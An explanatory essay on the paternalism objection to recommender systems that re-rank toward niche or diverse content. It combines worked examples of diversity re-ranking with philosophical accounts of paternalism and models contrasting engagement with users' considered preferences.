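# The paternalism objection to recommenders that steer users toward niche or diverse content

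## How does a recommender steer people toward niche or diverse content?

A recommender is software that chooses which songs, films, books or videos a user sees and in what order. Spotify, Netflix, YouTube and Amazon all use one. It mostly works by estimating, from what people have done before, what a particular person is likely to pick next. Many services then deliberately rank unfamiliar or little-known works higher than that estimate alone would put them. Critics call this paternalism, meaning roughly that someone else's idea of what is good for users has replaced the users' own choices. Whether the charge is fair depends partly on what the estimate measures and how far the service departs from it.

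### Predicting what someone will choose

The field took shape in the 1990s. *Recommender Systems*, an introduction by Castells and Jannach (2023), traces it to an email filter from the research centre Xerox PARC and to GroupLens, a 1994 system for recommending news. GroupLens found a reader's "neighbours", people whose past ratings resembled the reader's own, and recommended what those neighbours had rated highly. This technique, collaborative filtering, needs no information about the items themselves.

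A small table of ratings in the same work shows how it goes. User 1 has rated three items and has yet to try items 4 and 5. User 2 gave the same scores as user 1 to both of the items they have in common, and gave item 5 the full five stars. Three other people have rated item 4, and none of them gave it more than two. Item 5 is the obvious recommendation. In general, the predicted score is a weighted sum of other people's ratings, in which people count for more the more closely their ratings match the user's:

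predicted score of item i for user u = sum, over u's neighbours v, of similarity(u, v) × rating(v, i)

Later systems do the same job by learning a vector, or list of numbers, for each user and each item, then comparing the two to get a score. *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (Hansen, 2021), a thesis that includes work done at Spotify, used 40 numbers per track and represented each listener as a weighted average of the tracks they had played. Other methods look for items with features, such as genre, tempo or author, similar to those of items the user liked before. Large services usually combine both approaches.

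Early recommenders used star ratings, but current ones rely mostly on engagement, such as clicks, plays, watch time and return visits. They use this data to give each item a relevance score, which predicts how likely a user is to choose or like it. The score is based on revealed preference, an idea from economics in which a person's wants are inferred from their choices. If someone plays jazz every evening, the inference is that they want jazz. This doesn't establish why they play it or what they would have played if they'd had different options.

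### Why the order matters

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual sequence. A fast first pass cuts the catalogue, which may contain billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then gives each candidate a relevance score. Many systems re-rank the highest scorers by comparing them with one another. At the music service described in *Gryphon* (2026), more than 15 separate programs proposed 10,000 candidates for each request, and 3,000 of those candidates reached the final ranker.

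More than 120,000 tracks arrive on streaming services every day, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand*. A listener sees only a screenful, and is very unlikely to see a song ranked nine-hundredth. Prominence strongly affects what people play. Joining Today's Top Hits, a Spotify playlist that then had 18.5 million followers, raised a song's streams by almost 20 million, according to *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery*, a 2018 study by the economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel. Position within a list matters too. In *Digitally nudging users to explore off-profile recommendations*, Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2023) describe an exploratory music study in which people were more likely to pick genres distant from their own tastes when those genres were at the top.

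Choice architecture is the general term for how options are arranged and presented, which affects what people choose. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food where customers will notice it first. A ranked list of songs is also choice architecture.

### Niche is not the same as diverse

Niche items have a small audience. Diverse items differ from one another, or from what the user usually chooses. Castells and Jannach illustrate the difference with "Orinoco Flow" by Enya and "Highway to Hell" by AC/DC. Both songs are world-famous, so neither is niche, but together they make a very varied list. Two little-known tracks in the same obscure style would be niche but not varied. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) notes that the field has no common framework for these terms and that the measures overlap.

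How niche an item is can be measured by how few users have encountered it. In *Rank and Relevance in Novelty and Diversity Metrics for Recommender Systems*, Vargas and Castells use the probability that a user has not come across the item before or, to give very rare items more weight, the logarithm of its inverse popularity. With base-2 logarithms, a song that half of all users have heard scores 1, and one that 1 in 1,024 users has heard scores 10.

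Diversity needs more care, since the same word covers quantities that can move in opposite directions. Variety within one list is usually the average pairwise distance. Take every possible pair of items in the list, measure how different the two are, and average the results. For a list of n items:

diversity = (sum of the distances between all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

The order of the items doesn't affect this number, but the distance measure, which the designer chooses, affects it a lot. *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations* (2022) lists studies that based distance on Amazon's book categories, film genres, food ingredients and listeners' tags for artists. A folk song and a pop song can be far apart on one service and close together on another.

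Variety across users is measured over the whole catalogue, most simply by counting how many different items appear in at least one person's recommendations. It can be low even when each user's list is varied. If a service gave every user the same ten very different songs, only those ten would get any exposure. The opposite happens if each user gets ten near-identical songs but everyone gets a different ten.

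Another measure is the distance between the recommended items and what the user has already played, read or watched, usually calculated as an average or as the distance to the closest past item. Items outside the genres or styles a user has previously chosen or declared are off-profile. Alves and colleagues point out that a list can mix genres without including any that are new to the user. If someone already listens to both pop and folk, a list that is half pop and half folk is varied but contains no new genre.

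These distinctions affect what steering costs. Hansen looked at 2 million recommended tracks and checked which ones listeners skipped. A track's popularity had no correlation with skipping. Its closeness to the listener's past did: people skipped familiar-sounding tracks less. So sending people to little-known music may cost them little, while sending them away from their usual music may cost more. (Every track in the sample had already been recommended to someone, so the result does not extend to obscure songs picked at random.)

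### Re-ranking, with five songs

The standard way to add variety is to score everything for relevance first, and then build the list one item at a time with a second consideration in the sum. The method came from document search. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, wanted search results that answered the query without repeating each other. Recommender researchers took the rule over, and in a form close to the one in *DUM* (2014) it reads:

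score = (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × distance from the nearest item already chosen

The operator sets λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. At 0, the rule ranks items by relevance alone. At 1, relevance has no effect after the first pick. Some papers, including *Vector Retrieval with Similarity and Diversity* (2024), apply λ to relevance instead, so a high value there means what a low value means in this formula.

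Suppose a recommender can show a listener three songs and has five candidates. A, B and C are pop tracks with relevance 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, D is a folk track with relevance 0.60, and E is from a third genre with relevance 0.45. The distance between two tracks is 0.1 if they share a genre and 0.9 if they do not. With λ = 0, the list is A, B, C.

Now set λ to 0.3. The first place still goes to A, which has the highest relevance, because there is nothing yet to be distant from. The remaining scores are:

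| Track | Genre | Relevance | Score for second place | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pop | 0.90 | already in | already in |
| B | pop | 0.85 | 0.625 | **0.625** |
| C | pop | 0.80 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| D | folk | 0.60 | **0.690** | already in |
| E | third genre | 0.45 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

The sum for D is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. The sum for B is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.625, so D takes second place and the list becomes A, D, B. Its average pairwise distance has risen from 0.10 to 0.63, and its total predicted relevance has fallen from 2.55 to 2.35.

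The paternalism objection is about that loss. By the service's own estimate, this listener would have preferred C to D, but got D. If the scores are probabilities that the listener plays each track, the swap loses an average of one play for every five times the list appears. A higher λ increases the loss. When λ is just above one third, E replaces B as well, and the total drops to 1.95. The formula doesn't determine which value of λ is right, so somebody at the service has to choose one.

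Adding up the scores assumes that a song is worth the same whatever else is on the list. A third pop track may be worth less to someone who has just skipped two. People's moods also shift unpredictably, and Castells and Jannach suggest that a film service that can't tell whether someone wants a comedy or a documentary tonight does better to offer some of each than to fill the list with one. To the extent that this holds, 2.55 overstates what the all-pop list was worth.

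The second term in the formula can instead measure a track's unpopularity or its distance from the listener's past, rather than its distance from the rest of the list. Hansen tested these two versions separately, adding a weighted amount to the relevance score. Compared with Hansen's best relevance-only ranker, the unpopularity version at a middling weight lowered the average popularity of the recommendations by about 15 per cent and the share of tracks that listeners played without skipping by 1.8 per cent. The other version lowered similarity to the listener's past by about 13 per cent and the share played without skipping by 1.6 per cent. These losses are much smaller than in the five-song example, though they come from replaying logged sessions and not from a live test.

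Some services use a quota instead. The book recommender in *Effective Diversification of Multi-Carousel Book Recommendation* (2025) fills nine of a row's fifteen places with its top predictions, then fills the rest with new, surprising and dissimilar books in rotation. A recommender can also mix a list without departing from predicted behaviour. Spotify's method in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) learns what blend of music, podcasts and other content suits a user at a given moment. Spotify adopted it in March 2025 after it increased total listening in a test.

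### Boosts and exploration

Boosting unpopular items is cruder than re-ranking. The system raises the score of anything with a small audience, so little-known works climb in everyone's list at once. Exploration recommends items whose appeal the system cannot yet predict, in order to learn whether people like them. This helps counter a feedback loop in which highly ranked songs are seen and played more, and the next round of training uses those plays to rank the same songs high again. Without exploration, a song that is never shown cannot gather the plays that might raise its rank.

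In *Breaking the Loop*, Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of interrupting this loop on the YouTube Music homepage, with millions of daily visitors in each test. One corrected for the advantage that songs get from a prominent position. It raised the exposure of the least-shown fifth of items by 9.2 per cent and listening to music new to the user by 4.7 per cent, but engagement with songs in their first week of release fell by 3.4 per cent. Another gave extra points to items with uncertain predictions. First-day engagement with new releases rose by 7.75 per cent, listening to music new to the user did not change, and the variety of artists fell slightly. Neither had a detectable effect on overall use of the homepage. A plain bonus for recent releases worked for a few days, until the rest of the system reacted to the unclicked songs and cancelled out the bonus. Promoting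 unfamiliar music therefore covers several different goals, and a change that advances one can set back another. The tests ran for two weeks, which is too short to show whether anyone's listening changed permanently.

Steering can also happen outside the ranking. In a YouTube Music test, *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (2026) expanded the candidate pool with songs by artists new to the listener and attached a reason written by a language model to each suggestion.

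### The reasons operators give

The most common reason is that users will be happier. A Beatles fan gains little from a recommendation of "Yesterday", in an example from Castells and Jannach, and might gain a lot from a band they had never heard of. On film and music services, Alves and colleagues write, the ultimate aim of helping people discover things is more engagement and enjoyment, which operators generally expect to keep customers subscribed. (Studies that ask users directly give mixed answers.)

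Sales are another reason, since a large catalogue earns more if people also buy its obscure items. A third is fairness to artists, which is partly a commercial interest. Stray and colleagues observe that a music or television platform has to give its less popular artists and producers enough exposure to make staying worthwhile. Governments have their own goals too. Alves and colleagues cite a proposal to use recommenders and digital nudges to widen the range of news and information citizens see online, modelled on duties that European states already have for audiovisual media.

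Operators often don't separate these reasons. The Spotify study in Hansen's thesis opens with the claim that, by shifting what people listen to, designers can "maintain healthy consumption patterns needed for long term platform health and success".

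## When is such steering paternalistic?

An operator that ranks a folk track above a pop track might do so to benefit the listener, to support the folk singer or to protect its own subscription income. The listener sees the same list in each case. Under most definitions, whether the ranking is paternalistic depends on the operator's reason, so the objection can be right about one service and wrong about another that runs identical software.

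The objection is strongest against a service that acts for the listener's sake. In numbered steps, it runs:

1. What people choose is the best evidence of what they want.
2. A diversity term moves some items above others that, on this evidence, the user would prefer.
3. The service does this because it thinks the result is good for the user.
4. The user has not agreed to it.
5. Adults' tastes are theirs to govern.

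So the steering wrongs the user.

Premises 1 and 2 together establish that the list departs from what the user wants. Without premise 1, a relevance score would only be a forecast of behaviour, and departing from a forecast doesn't override anyone's wishes. Premises 3 and 4 make the departure paternalistic, and premise 5 makes it a wrong. The argument doesn't depend on the listener ending up worse off. The complaint would stand even if D became their favourite song of the year, just as someone can object to a friend ordering for them in a restaurant even if the food is good. The argument leaves open how serious the wrong is. One unrequested song in three is a small matter, and the critic only has to hold that it counts against the service and needs a justification.

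### Why tastes might be the user's own business

Premise 5 comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that no one may compel an adult to do something merely for that adult's own good. In *Paternalism*, an essay on Mill's position, Gerald Dworkin finds two kinds of argument for this view. One is the utilitarian argument that interference tends to do more harm than good, and the other rests on the value of free choice itself. Dworkin argues that the utilitarian argument can support only a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban on it.

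The utilitarian argument assumes that people are the best judges of their own good. Psychologists and economists have seriously weakened that assumption by showing that people are biased, lazy and weak-willed, and that an outsider can sometimes see better what would serve them. Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, accepts much of this but keeps the assumption for harmless pastimes. Most people may find stamp collecting trivial, yet a collector who gets peace and joy from it isn't making a mistake that somebody else could correct. The music a person plays while cooking seems to belong in the same category. If so, the best-judge argument is weak for smoking and pensions but fairly strong for music and films. It is weaker for a song the listener has never heard, since knowing what you enjoy doesn't tell you much about things you haven't tried.

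Mill's other argument applies even when people judge badly. He wrote that a person's way of laying out their life is best "because it is his own mode". On this view, a narrow taste in music deserves some respect simply because it is the listener's own. But Mill was mainly worried about compulsion, and Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, points out that he approved of reasoning, persuading and entreating as ways of changing what others do. Re-ranking falls somewhere between compulsion and persuasion, because it gives listeners no reasons but doesn't force them to do anything.

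Art may also be a special case. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, Nguyen observes that people will take a doctor's word about which pills to swallow, but that it seems odd to conclude that a Thelonious Monk recording is brilliant purely because a jazz expert said so. Nguyen explains this by comparing art appreciation to playing a game. Players try to win, but often what they value is the playing. Similarly, people try to judge a film correctly, but most of the value lies in working out the judgment, which they miss if they adopt an expert's verdict.

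Nguyen's main example is a museum visitor called Brandon, who always rents the audio tour. Brandon looks only at the paintings and details the tour points out, and accepts its verdicts once he can see what it describes. He has seen the works for himself, and his opinions are reliable. Nguyen still thinks Brandon is missing something important, because he never decides where to look or comes up with his own interpretation.

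Nguyen's principle helps the objection less than it might seem to, because it is about reaching judgements, and a service that suggests a folk song leaves the listener to judge it. Nguyen regards the principle as compatible with acting on recommendations. One explanation, from the philosopher Robert Hopkins, is that nobody can judge a work before encountering it, so the demand to judge for oneself doesn't yet apply. Being led to unfamiliar things can even be a good start. Nguyen used to eat fast food uncritically, until a trip with a friend who knew more about food. After the trip, the burgers no longer appealed to Nguyen, who counts the change as an improvement. Besides, a listener who plays whatever is on a relevance-only list has handed over as many decisions as one who plays whatever is on a varied list.

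Martínez Marín's *Varieties of Aesthetic Autonomy* distinguishes experiencing works first-hand from understanding why they are good, which is where Nguyen's account belongs, and distinguishes both from a personal kind of autonomy that includes deciding for oneself which works deserve one's interest. This last principle bears more directly on recommenders. If a recommender intrudes on any kind of autonomy, it is the personal kind, because the recommender settles which few songs from an enormous catalogue a listener will consider. Premise 5 is most plausible when it means that adults should decide what is worth their attention. But that standard is demanding, because every ranking makes part of that decision for them, including one with no diversity term.

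### Is a re-ranked list paternalism at all?

Dworkin's definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, has three conditions: someone interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, does so without that person's consent, and does so only because they believe it will improve that person's welfare or promote that person's interests or values.

Most re-ranking meets the condition about consent, since users don't know about it and so haven't agreed to it. Interference is harder to establish, because Track C is still in the catalogue and the listener can find it by searching. Dworkin doubts that gentle changes in presentation limit anyone's liberty or autonomy. A warning on a cigarette packet doesn't, for example, and Dworkin suggests that "benevolence" would describe many such measures just as well as "paternalism".

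A critic can still argue that some steering is paternalistic, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, as clear cases of interference. The entry also considers a narrower test for nudges, which are changes in presentation that alter behaviour while leaving every option open. On this test, a nudge limits someone's autonomy if, on learning of its influence, they would reject it and it would stop working. A row called "Picked for you" might fail the test if it reserved every third place for items meant to improve the listener and didn't disclose this, but it's hard to see how a row called "Something different" could fail.

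The word "only" in Dworkin's definition is also a problem. Suppose a company diversifies its recommendations partly to keep its subscribers and partly because it thinks variety is good for them. Read literally, the definition doesn't count this as paternalism, and it would exclude nearly every other commercial recommender too. Dworkin asks whether the condition is too strong. A more workable test would be whether the company would have set λ as high if it had cared only about its income.

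Seana Shiffrin puts less weight on liberty. For her, paternalism means substituting your judgement for someone else's, in a matter that is properly theirs to control, because you think yours is better. Cholbi reports that Shiffrin describes this as an attempt to "take over or control" another person's agency. The aim need not be that person's good. Whether re-ranking is paternalistic in this sense depends on whether it intrudes on a matter that is the listener's to control. Listeners never controlled the order of songs on a company's home page, but what they play next is up to them. A list of three songs leaves that choice with them, while an autoplay queue that starts D as soon as A finishes comes much closer to making it for them.

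One of Cholbi's examples closely resembles what a recommender does. Someone who wants a friend to be more frugal disables the pop-up advertisements on the friend's computer that feed a compulsive spending habit. The friend can still buy everything they could before, and only what appears on the screen has changed. Cholbi nevertheless considers this paternalistic, and more objectionable than encouraging the friend's frugality by refusing birthday presents.

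Jonathan Quong focuses instead on what the paternalist thinks of the other person. Under his definition, as set out in Koenig's *Exploring Ways to Justify Paternalism* (2012), a paternalistic act must aim to benefit someone in a decision they face and be motivated by a negative judgement of their ability to handle that decision well, assuming that they have the relevant information. The act doesn't have to restrict anyone's liberty. Koenig imagines a student, John, who is staying in to revise while his mother screens his calls so that his friends can't tempt him out. John wasn't planning to go out, so she blocks nothing he meant to do, but Koenig still considers her paternalistic because she assumes that he would give in.

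The part about information matters for recommenders. One service may swap in D because it thinks the listener would happily play it but doesn't know it exists. Quong's definition doesn't apply here, because the swap fills a gap in the listener's knowledge. Another service may think the listener knows all about folk and keeps choosing pop out of laziness. If it makes the same swap to correct this, it is acting paternalistically under Quong's definition. Dworkin's conditions would treat the two services alike, since both leave the listener's liberty as it was. Shiffrin's would count against the second service, but only to the extent that it makes the listener's choice for them rather than adding a suggestion.

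Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is wrong, because it expresses the idea that the other person can't make good judgements for themselves. On this view, even mild steering can be wrong, because paternalism doesn't require force. Cornell discusses the example of a government that offers gay people free psychotherapy to change their orientation, in the hope of making them happier. The offer is paternalistic even though nobody has to accept it.

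If Cornell is right that paternalism is wrong because it is insulting, then a recommender's labels matter, since "Broaden your taste" might insult a listener in a way that "New to you" would not. It's less clear how a hidden re-ranking could insult a listener who never finds out about it. Cholbi argues instead that paternalism is insulting because it intrudes on someone's agency, so the intrusion can be wrong even if nobody notices it. This seems to better explain why people might mind secret steering.

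### Milder and stronger kinds

Philosophers use an example of Mill's to distinguish soft paternalism from hard paternalism. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody there speaks his language well enough to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, defines hard paternalism as paternalism toward people whose choices are known to be voluntary enough to count as their own.

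A listener who has only ever come across pop hasn't really chosen against folk, and recommending some is a way to find out whether they would. Another listener has tried folk, skipped it twenty times and gone back to pop. Continuing to recommend folk to that listener for their own good is hard paternalism.

How long a re-ranker keeps recommending a song that the listener skips depends on λ, the weight on diversity. In the five-song example, D began with a relevance of 0.60, and each skip would lower that figure. With λ at 0.3, D drops out of the list fairly soon, once its relevance falls below about 0.46. With λ at 0.5, D stays until its relevance falls below 0.05, by which point the service's own estimate is that the listener almost certainly doesn't want the song. The same formula can therefore produce soft paternalism at one setting and hard paternalism at another, so judging a real service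 requires knowing how it responds to repeated refusals.

Paternalism can also be about either means or ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with road safety. Some people care more about safety than convenience but don't bother with a seatbelt, and making them wear one serves an aim they already have. A compulsory helmet overrides the aim of a motorcyclist who prefers feeling the wind in their hair to being safer. *Future Imperfect*, which deals with behavioural economics and government paternalism, describes paternalism about ends as a government agency deciding that people have misjudged their own ends.

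A listener may want to discover new music but play the same playlist every evening out of habit. Some unfamiliar songs would help them do what they already want. Another listener wants familiar songs while they cook and isn't trying to discover anything. A service that gives this person variety, on the view that people ought to have broad tastes, is overriding what they want. Cholbi argues that overriding a person's ends is generally more objectionable than overriding their choice of means, because it reaches further into what makes them the person they are and shows more distrust of them. But both listeners play the same songs every night, so a service that has only their plays to go on can't tell which of them it is helping.

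### Five cases

Suppose a service mixes its lists because users say in surveys that they enjoy mixed lists more. This is hardly paternalism on any of the definitions, since the service is applying the users' own standard and doesn't assume that their judgement is poor. If the surveys are right, the original scores undervalued D, and premise 2 is false because the listener did not prefer C in the first place. Someone who dislikes variety may get it because most people like it, but misjudging a person's taste implies nothing about their ability to choose. The case is trickier when people say they want documentaries and then pick comedies. A service that goes with what they said is assuming that they fall short of their own aims, which is a mild form of paternalism about means.

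The objection applies best when a service promotes items outside a user's profile in order to broaden the user's tastes, because someone has then decided what would be good for the user. The usual defence is that people can't appreciate many valuable things until they have tried them. Sládeček discusses a version of this argument in which the state creates opportunities to experience opera. Quong rejects the argument because he thinks officials who push people toward valuable things treat them as unable to appreciate those things unaided.

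Sládeček replies that Quong overlooks an ordinary reason why people stay away from the opera, which is that the opera house may be hard to reach. Officials who build a road to it let people find out whether they like opera, without implying anything about anyone's intelligence or character. A folk song ranked nine-hundredth is in much the same position as an opera house with no road. But the comparison is limited, because a new road leaves the cinema where it was, whereas a short list has a fixed number of places, so D can move up only by pushing C out. Adding a separate row of unfamiliar music below the usual one is closer to building a road.

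Quong judges paternalism by friends more leniently than paternalism by the state, because a friend may have reliable knowledge of someone's character and hopes. A recommender falls somewhere between the two, since it may have ten years of a person's listening history but no information about what they hoped to get out of listening.

The steering is also usually invisible. Reviglio (2019), in *Serendipity as an emerging design principle of the infosphere*, defends designing online services for serendipity, roughly finding something valuable by accident, but acknowledges that this might amount to "stealthy paternalism". A user looking at A, D, B can't tell whether D is there because the system expects them to like it or because someone thinks they should hear more folk. This secrecy is mainly relevant to premise 4, because users can't agree to or refuse a policy they don't know about. A notice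 explaining the policy would remove the secrecy, but it wouldn't mean that users had consented, and the service would still be deciding what was good for them.

Suppose that the service boosts small artists to raise their incomes. It ranks D second because the folk singer needs the plays. Nobody at the company thinks that this is good for the listener, so premise 3 is false and the steering isn't paternalistic under Dworkin's or Quong's definition. Plenty of nudges are likewise meant to benefit someone other than the person being nudged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of using pictures of starving infants to get people to donate to Oxfam.

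The listener may still have a different complaint, that the service is using their listening time to benefit someone else. In Kantian terms, it treats them as a means. (Kantians also object that paternalism treats people as means to their own good.) How serious the complaint is depends partly on what the service has told them. A listener can decide whether to help if a row's title makes clear that it supports new artists, but can reasonably feel misled if the row is called "Made for you". The complaint is also less serious if the steering does little to worsen their listening, and Hansen's findings on skipping suggest that this may be the case.

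On Shiffrin's account, this case could still be paternalistic even though only the artists gain. The company might believe that listeners ought to support struggling musicians but won't do so on their own. It would then be substituting its moral judgment for theirs in a matter that is theirs to decide. If the company only wants musicians to earn more, and has no opinion about its customers' moral judgment, the charge doesn't apply.

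Motives are harder to identify behind a national-content rule, such as a law requiring film services to give domestic works a prominent place. Legislators who want to keep local film crews in work, or to keep a language alive for future speakers, are acting for other people's good, which isn't paternalism toward viewers. A viewer who resents the rule is much like a taxpayer who resents a subsidy, because the state is using the viewer's attention for a purpose the viewer may not share. Other legislators may think that viewers would be better off for watching films from their own country, and that is paternalism. Dworkin would call it impure, because the law restricts the services in order to benefit viewers. Both sorts of legislator can vote for the same bill. Sládeček notes that purely paternalistic laws are difficult or even impossible to identify for this reason, so such a rule may be paternalistic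 only in part.

The last case is a diversity setting that users choose for themselves. Someone moves a slider from "familiar" to "adventurous", and the service raises λ. Premise 4 is then false, and the charge of paternalism fails, since Cholbi and Dworkin both treat consent as removing it. Even if the user dislikes some of the unfamiliar songs, the service is doing what they asked. This holds only if they understood what the slider does and moved it themselves. If the company sets it to "adventurous" by default, in a menu that few people open, it can't claim that users asked for unfamiliar songs.

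### Which premises the replies dispute

Some people reject premise 1 because they think behaviour is a poor guide to what users want. If they are right, swapping C for D may not override anyone's wishes. Others reply that maximising engagement also steers users. They dispute the assumption behind premise 2 that a ranking by relevance alone is a neutral starting point and that only the diversity term departs from it.

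Premise 5 is harder to apply because tastes change with exposure, so the service has helped form the tastes that users are supposed to govern. Libertarian paternalism is the view that nudging people toward what they themselves would judge better is legitimate if they can easily decline. Its supporters accept premise 3 but argue that premise 4 matters less, because a user who can switch the steering off doesn't need to have agreed to it beforehand.

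Finally, some defenders treat certain works as merit goods, which deserve more consumption than people choose for themselves. These defenders can deny premise 3 by arguing that they promote the works for the sake of the culture as a whole, but they must then answer the complaint that they use listeners as a means. Or they can accept that the promotion is for the listener's own good and reject premise 5.

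## Do clicks and plays show what people want?

There is good evidence against the critic's first premise, which is that people's choices are the best evidence of what they want. But that evidence does less to justify a diversity term than one might expect.

### Why trust behaviour at all?

Clicks and plays can be better evidence of what people want than survey answers, because choosing takes more commitment. Someone who watches a film gives up two hours and the chance to watch something else, whereas ticking "documentaries" on a sign-up form takes a second. Plays are also more specific, since they show which record a jazz fan wanted at eleven on a Tuesday night and not just that the person likes jazz. People have little reason to fake these choices, because most listen alone and gain nothing by playing songs they dislike. In surveys, they are tempted to describe themselves as slightly better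 than they are, for example by claiming to read more translated fiction and watch less reality television. A service that relied on those answers might fill the screen with films that people say they want but don't watch.

There is also a practical argument for using clicks and plays. Although Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) criticize relying on engagement, they point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than services get from watching what people do.

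An action is much stronger evidence of what someone wants when it takes effort. Typing a singer's name into a search box takes some effort, but an autoplay queue can run while the listener washes up, so a play that the service started itself is weak evidence that anyone wanted the song.

Critics of engagement usually propose considered preference as the standard instead. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, define considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Clicks can fall short of this standard, for example when people complain about how angry online discussion has become and then click on the angriest posts. Most of the research is about self-control rather than missing information or options.

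### One user, two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues start with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps without quite meaning to. The host, who wants the guest to be happy, treats this behaviour as a preference and refills the bowl, which would have been fine if it had held salad.

In their model, a user going through a stream of videos or posts has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but it still gives up W for each one. The impulsive self reacts only to the item just seen. With probability p the item hooks it, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The reflective self can end the session only when the impulsive self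 isn't hooked.

A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts as long as the reflective self is interested, which is 1/(1 − q) items on average. The second lasts until the impulsive self lets go, which takes another p/(1 − p) items. Adding up what the user gets and loses in each phase gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the second figure is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", meaning the pull to have just one more.

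Take W = 1 and v = 2, and compare four kinds of content:

| Content | p | q | Average session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 items | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 items | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 items | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.833 | 0.8 | 10 items | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same average session length, but the user gets four times as much out of one as out of the other. A service that measures only session length can't tell which change it has made. If it keeps raising p because engagement is rising, engagement will keep rising until the visit is worth nothing to the user. If it raises p any further, the user will quit, which a company that took every earlier increase as a sign of satisfaction won't expect.

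In the model, the service's only goal is to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it treats long sessions as a sign of happiness, not because of greed. A well-meaning outsider, such as someone who writes a browser plug-in to re-rank a feed, would make the same mistake with the same data.

Catchy things can also be good for people. In another version of the model, making content more moreish also makes it more valuable, as a good chorus might. If v rises by as much as p does, the user in the table does best when p is about 0.55, where a visit is worth 6.5 instead of 5. Maximising engagement even comes close to maximising value when nothing on the service is very moreish and everything is about equally worthwhile. A playlist for cooking may well be nearer to this than an endless feed of short videos, but the paper is theoretical and has no data on either.

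If the model is right, the number of people who come back is better evidence of value than the minutes they spend, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. A service could also ask people how long they meant to stay. In the third row, they meant to watch five items and watched eight, so the gap of three directly measures moreishness.

None of this favours varied content in particular, because variety has no value of its own in either formula. In the model, a mixed feed has the average moreishness and value of its sources, so replacing pop with folk helps only if folk is less moreish or worth more to the user.

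### Choosing between tempting and enriching items

The two-selves model is about how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask which item they pick, so their model is closer to a page of films or albums. Each item has an enrichment value, meaning what the user gets from it by their own lights, and a temptation value, meaning its pull at the moment of choosing. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

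choice score = w × enrichment + (1 − w) × temptation

Here w is the weight this user gives to enrichment when choosing. The user can always do something else instead, such as sleeping, studying or using another app, and weighs those options in the same way. The recommender's goal is to maximise the enrichment of what the user ends up doing, on or off the service.

Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a user who will gamble online if nothing on a video service appeals. With invented values and w = 0.25, the options might look like this:

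| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk on language models | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| *MythBusters*, a popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Online gambling | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

If the service recommends the most enriching item, a talk, the user ignores it and gambles. If it recommends whatever the user is most likely to click, the user watches cat videos, which is a little better than gambling. The best single recommendation is *MythBusters*, because it is tempting enough that the user chooses it over gambling and it is worth more than the cat videos. But if the service shows both *MythBusters* and the cat videos, the user picks the cat videos. An extra suggestion can therefore do harm here, unlike in a standard recommender, where the user can ignore it.

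Offering more variety may not correct for temptation, and it could leave a user who is prone to temptation worse off. Anwar and colleagues note that a larger pool of options is more likely to contain something very tempting that draws users away from what they would value more.

To use the model, a service has to estimate two quantities it can't observe. It does so by comparing clicks with ratings, assuming that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. It also needs to know how enriching people's alternatives are, which it could learn from short surveys.

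In simulations with 1,000 artificial users and 250 items, the method beat recommenders that relied on clicks, ratings, enrichment or temptation alone. A second test used real film ratings from MovieLens, a collection of 32 million ratings by about 201,000 people. MovieLens doesn't record which films people were offered and turned down, so the researchers simulated the clicks. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings, fitted their model to the resulting data, and treated the fitted model as the truth when comparing recommenders. Both tests show that the method works on people who behave as the model assumes, but they don't establish whether film viewers behave that way.

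Anwar and colleagues compare their approach to libertarian paternalism but don't think it is really paternalistic. They say they are "not imposing any moral constraints beyond users' underlying preferences or desires". They argue that any recommender has to serve either the self that clicks or the self that reflects, so serving the second imposes no more on users than serving the first. They add that users could choose at the outset between this system and an engagement-based one, and would always choose this one.

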